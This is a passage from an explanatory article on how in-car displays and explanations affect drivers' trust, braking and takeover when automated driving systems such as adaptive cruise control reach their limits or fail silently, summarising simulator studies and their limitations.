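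The full message has seven words and takes well over two seconds to speak, so the car would already be braking before the driver heard the reason. Timing also affects trust. DBusiness' *Report: Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, whose team found that explanations promoted trust only if people received them before the car acted. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a dissertation with two simulator experiments and two on public roads, also reports that advance alerts reduced anxiety and raised trust, but that too much information overwhelmed drivers.

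### A continuous picture of the braking limit

The best evidence that information can improve braking comes from a wordless display. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a cruise control that kept a 1.5-second gap and could brake at no more than 0.28 g (2.7 m/s²). Some drivers had a small dashboard screen that showed a yellow shape.

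The display showed a shape that moved down the screen as the time gap shrank, widened as the closing speed rose and grew taller as the time to collision fell. The shape was a triangle when the car was closing in on the leader or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the leader was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit. The shape's height was based on the inverse of the time to collision, which is the same quantity as looming, so the display magnified a cue that drivers already use but may notice late because it changes gradually.

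In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked at up to 0.9 g. At that rate a car slows by 4.4 m/s in half a second, while the cruise control needs 1.6 seconds to slow by as much. Drivers with the display braked more often in these situations. They also reacted about equally fast however far the cruise control's braking fell short of what was needed, while drivers without the display took longer when the shortfall was larger. There were five collisions without the display and none with it. With so few drivers, one or two people could account for most of those collisions, so the reaction times are stronger evidence.

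The display gave no measurable benefit in rain, when the radar lost the car ahead and the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed. The shape on the display faded as the rain grew heavier and froze when the radar failed, but the fading made the freeze harder to see. Drivers also tended to switch the cruise control off in rain, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse.

Seppelt and Lee tested the common objection that continuous displays distract drivers. They had drivers listen to restaurant descriptions and answer questions about them. In rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but not quite significant. The display apparently made following another car less demanding.

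The experiment also made failures easier to detect in other ways. A 20-minute drive could include 44 failures, but drivers who go months without one may stop looking at the screen. The experimenters had also told everyone the braking limit and asked them to keep a gap of 1.5 seconds.

Neither experiment used a learned controller. Koo's car braked at programmed events, and Seppelt and Lee's cruise control followed fixed rules. The findings may still apply to learned controllers, because drivers can't see the code in either kind of car and have to judge it by its behaviour. How fast drivers can read or brake also doesn't depend on how engineers built the controller. A manufacturer could also display the gap and closing speed for any controller without explaining its network.

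The dashed lines are harder to apply to a learned controller. It may also have a fixed maximum braking force, but it can fail far below that limit, for example by repeating its last action when the car ahead slows. Nobody knows in advance where to draw a line for such a fault.

### Trust and takeover in silent failures

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied faults that occur without warning. Forty-eight drivers supervised a simulated car that failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Experimenters had driven and recorded the routes, so the car didn't use a learned controller either.

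One group of drivers had no extra display. Another saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw the car's planned path as a green line on the road, and a fourth saw both. When the car missed a hazard, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran through it, so a driver could discover the fault by comparing the display with the road.

The displays affected trust and awareness differently. Boxes alone raised drivers' self-rated awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display (the average rating was 5.2). The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and the path and boxes together raised it by 20.8 (the average rating was 46). But adding the path to the boxes reduced self-rated awareness by 0.45 points. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so the path raised their trust in a car that had just planned to drive into a hazard.

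Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, and the type of display had no significant main effect on whether they did. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Darkness and hidden hazards had much larger effects. Drivers who rated their awareness higher took over more often, and the researchers suggest that displays may help by raising awareness. But drivers gave these ratings in a questionnaire after the event, and someone who had just avoided a collision could easily conclude that they had been paying attention.

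The success rate may also overstate how many crashes drivers would have avoided. The simulator counted a takeover as successful if the driver pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% or turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees before the collision. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 15 metres in that time and needs 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so many of the later takeovers would probably have ended in a crash.

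### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means leaving the car in control of a situation it can't handle. It often begins with a wrong mental model. In an NHTSA study of early adopters of adaptive cruise control, only two participants knew that their car's system didn't detect stopped vehicles. Participants' trust grew with experience, but they made few critical errors and didn't appear to become more complacent. Seppelt and Lee, however, cite a 1995 experiment in which drivers failed to brake for a stationary queue because they believed the cruise control would, and a 1997 experiment in which an unexpected acceleration led to a collision in a third of cases.

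Under-reliance means taking control from a car that would have driven safely on its own. When the dashboard in Kaufman's experiment showed a wrong action and a wrong reason, participants chose to take over 84% of the time, even though the car was driving perfectly. People can also be slow to trust a system again. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, cruise control became less reliable during each spell of rain or traffic, then recovered towards the end. Drivers used it less during the recovery than they had at the same level of reliability during the decline.

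Unnecessary braking can lead drivers to believe a false explanation or, later, to reject a true one. If a car brakes on an empty road and the dashboard shows "a pedestrian is crossing", the driver should usually press the accelerator before someone hits the car from behind, but a driver who believes the message will let the car stop. After seeing too many false messages, a driver may override the car when there really is a pedestrian, hidden by a parked van. None of these experiments included a car that braked without a cause, so they don't show how often drivers would make either mistake.
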